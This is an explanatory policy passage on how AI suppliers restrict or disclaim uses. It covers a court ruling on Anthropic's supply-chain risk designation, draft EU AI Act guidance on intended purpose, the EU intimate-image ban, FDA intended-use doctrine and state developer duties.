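A supplier can put limits in its terms, but a powerful customer may reject them. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear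 the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The ruling concerned the designation and does not establish that suppliers can never restrict a use. But it could discourage them from seeking restrictions on government customers, especially because enforcing a limit requires some continuing control over the model.

### Disclaiming a use

Critics of laws based on intended purpose object that a supplier can avoid duties by saying its product is not for a certain use, while still making money from customers who use it that way. The chatbot company could forbid using its product for recruitment in its terms of service, but still show a recruiter in its advertisements.

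Under the draft EU guidelines, forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it from the system's intended purpose if the supplier's examples or marketing promote that use. Any limits must be clear and consistent across all the supplier's materials. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The draft also focuses on what the supplier writes. A supplier could exclude recruitment in every document and then do nothing when its logs show thousands of customers ranking CVs. The draft's general principles do not specify whether the supplier has to check those logs or act on them. A rule requiring suppliers to enforce their own exclusions would be harder to evade, but suppliers would have to monitor their customers more closely.

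The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent covers systems whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also covers systems for which the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the supplier has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. A disclaimer alone therefore does not protect the supplier. This approach works for a type of output that is almost always harmful, but it would be difficult to extend to ranking, because the same chatbot might rank job applicants in one conversation and holiday destinations in the next.

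Under US law, a device's intended use depends on its maker's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from advertisements, statements by sales staff and the product's design. A "not medical advice" disclaimer will therefore not protect an app that its maker promotes for diagnosing cancer. However, if a device is already legally on the market, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it for something else does not by itself show that the maker intends that use.

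In California and New York, a developer's duties depend mainly on computing power and revenue, so it cannot escape them by disclaiming a use. A company that forbids customers from designing weapons with its model must still explain how it assesses whether the model could help them do so.
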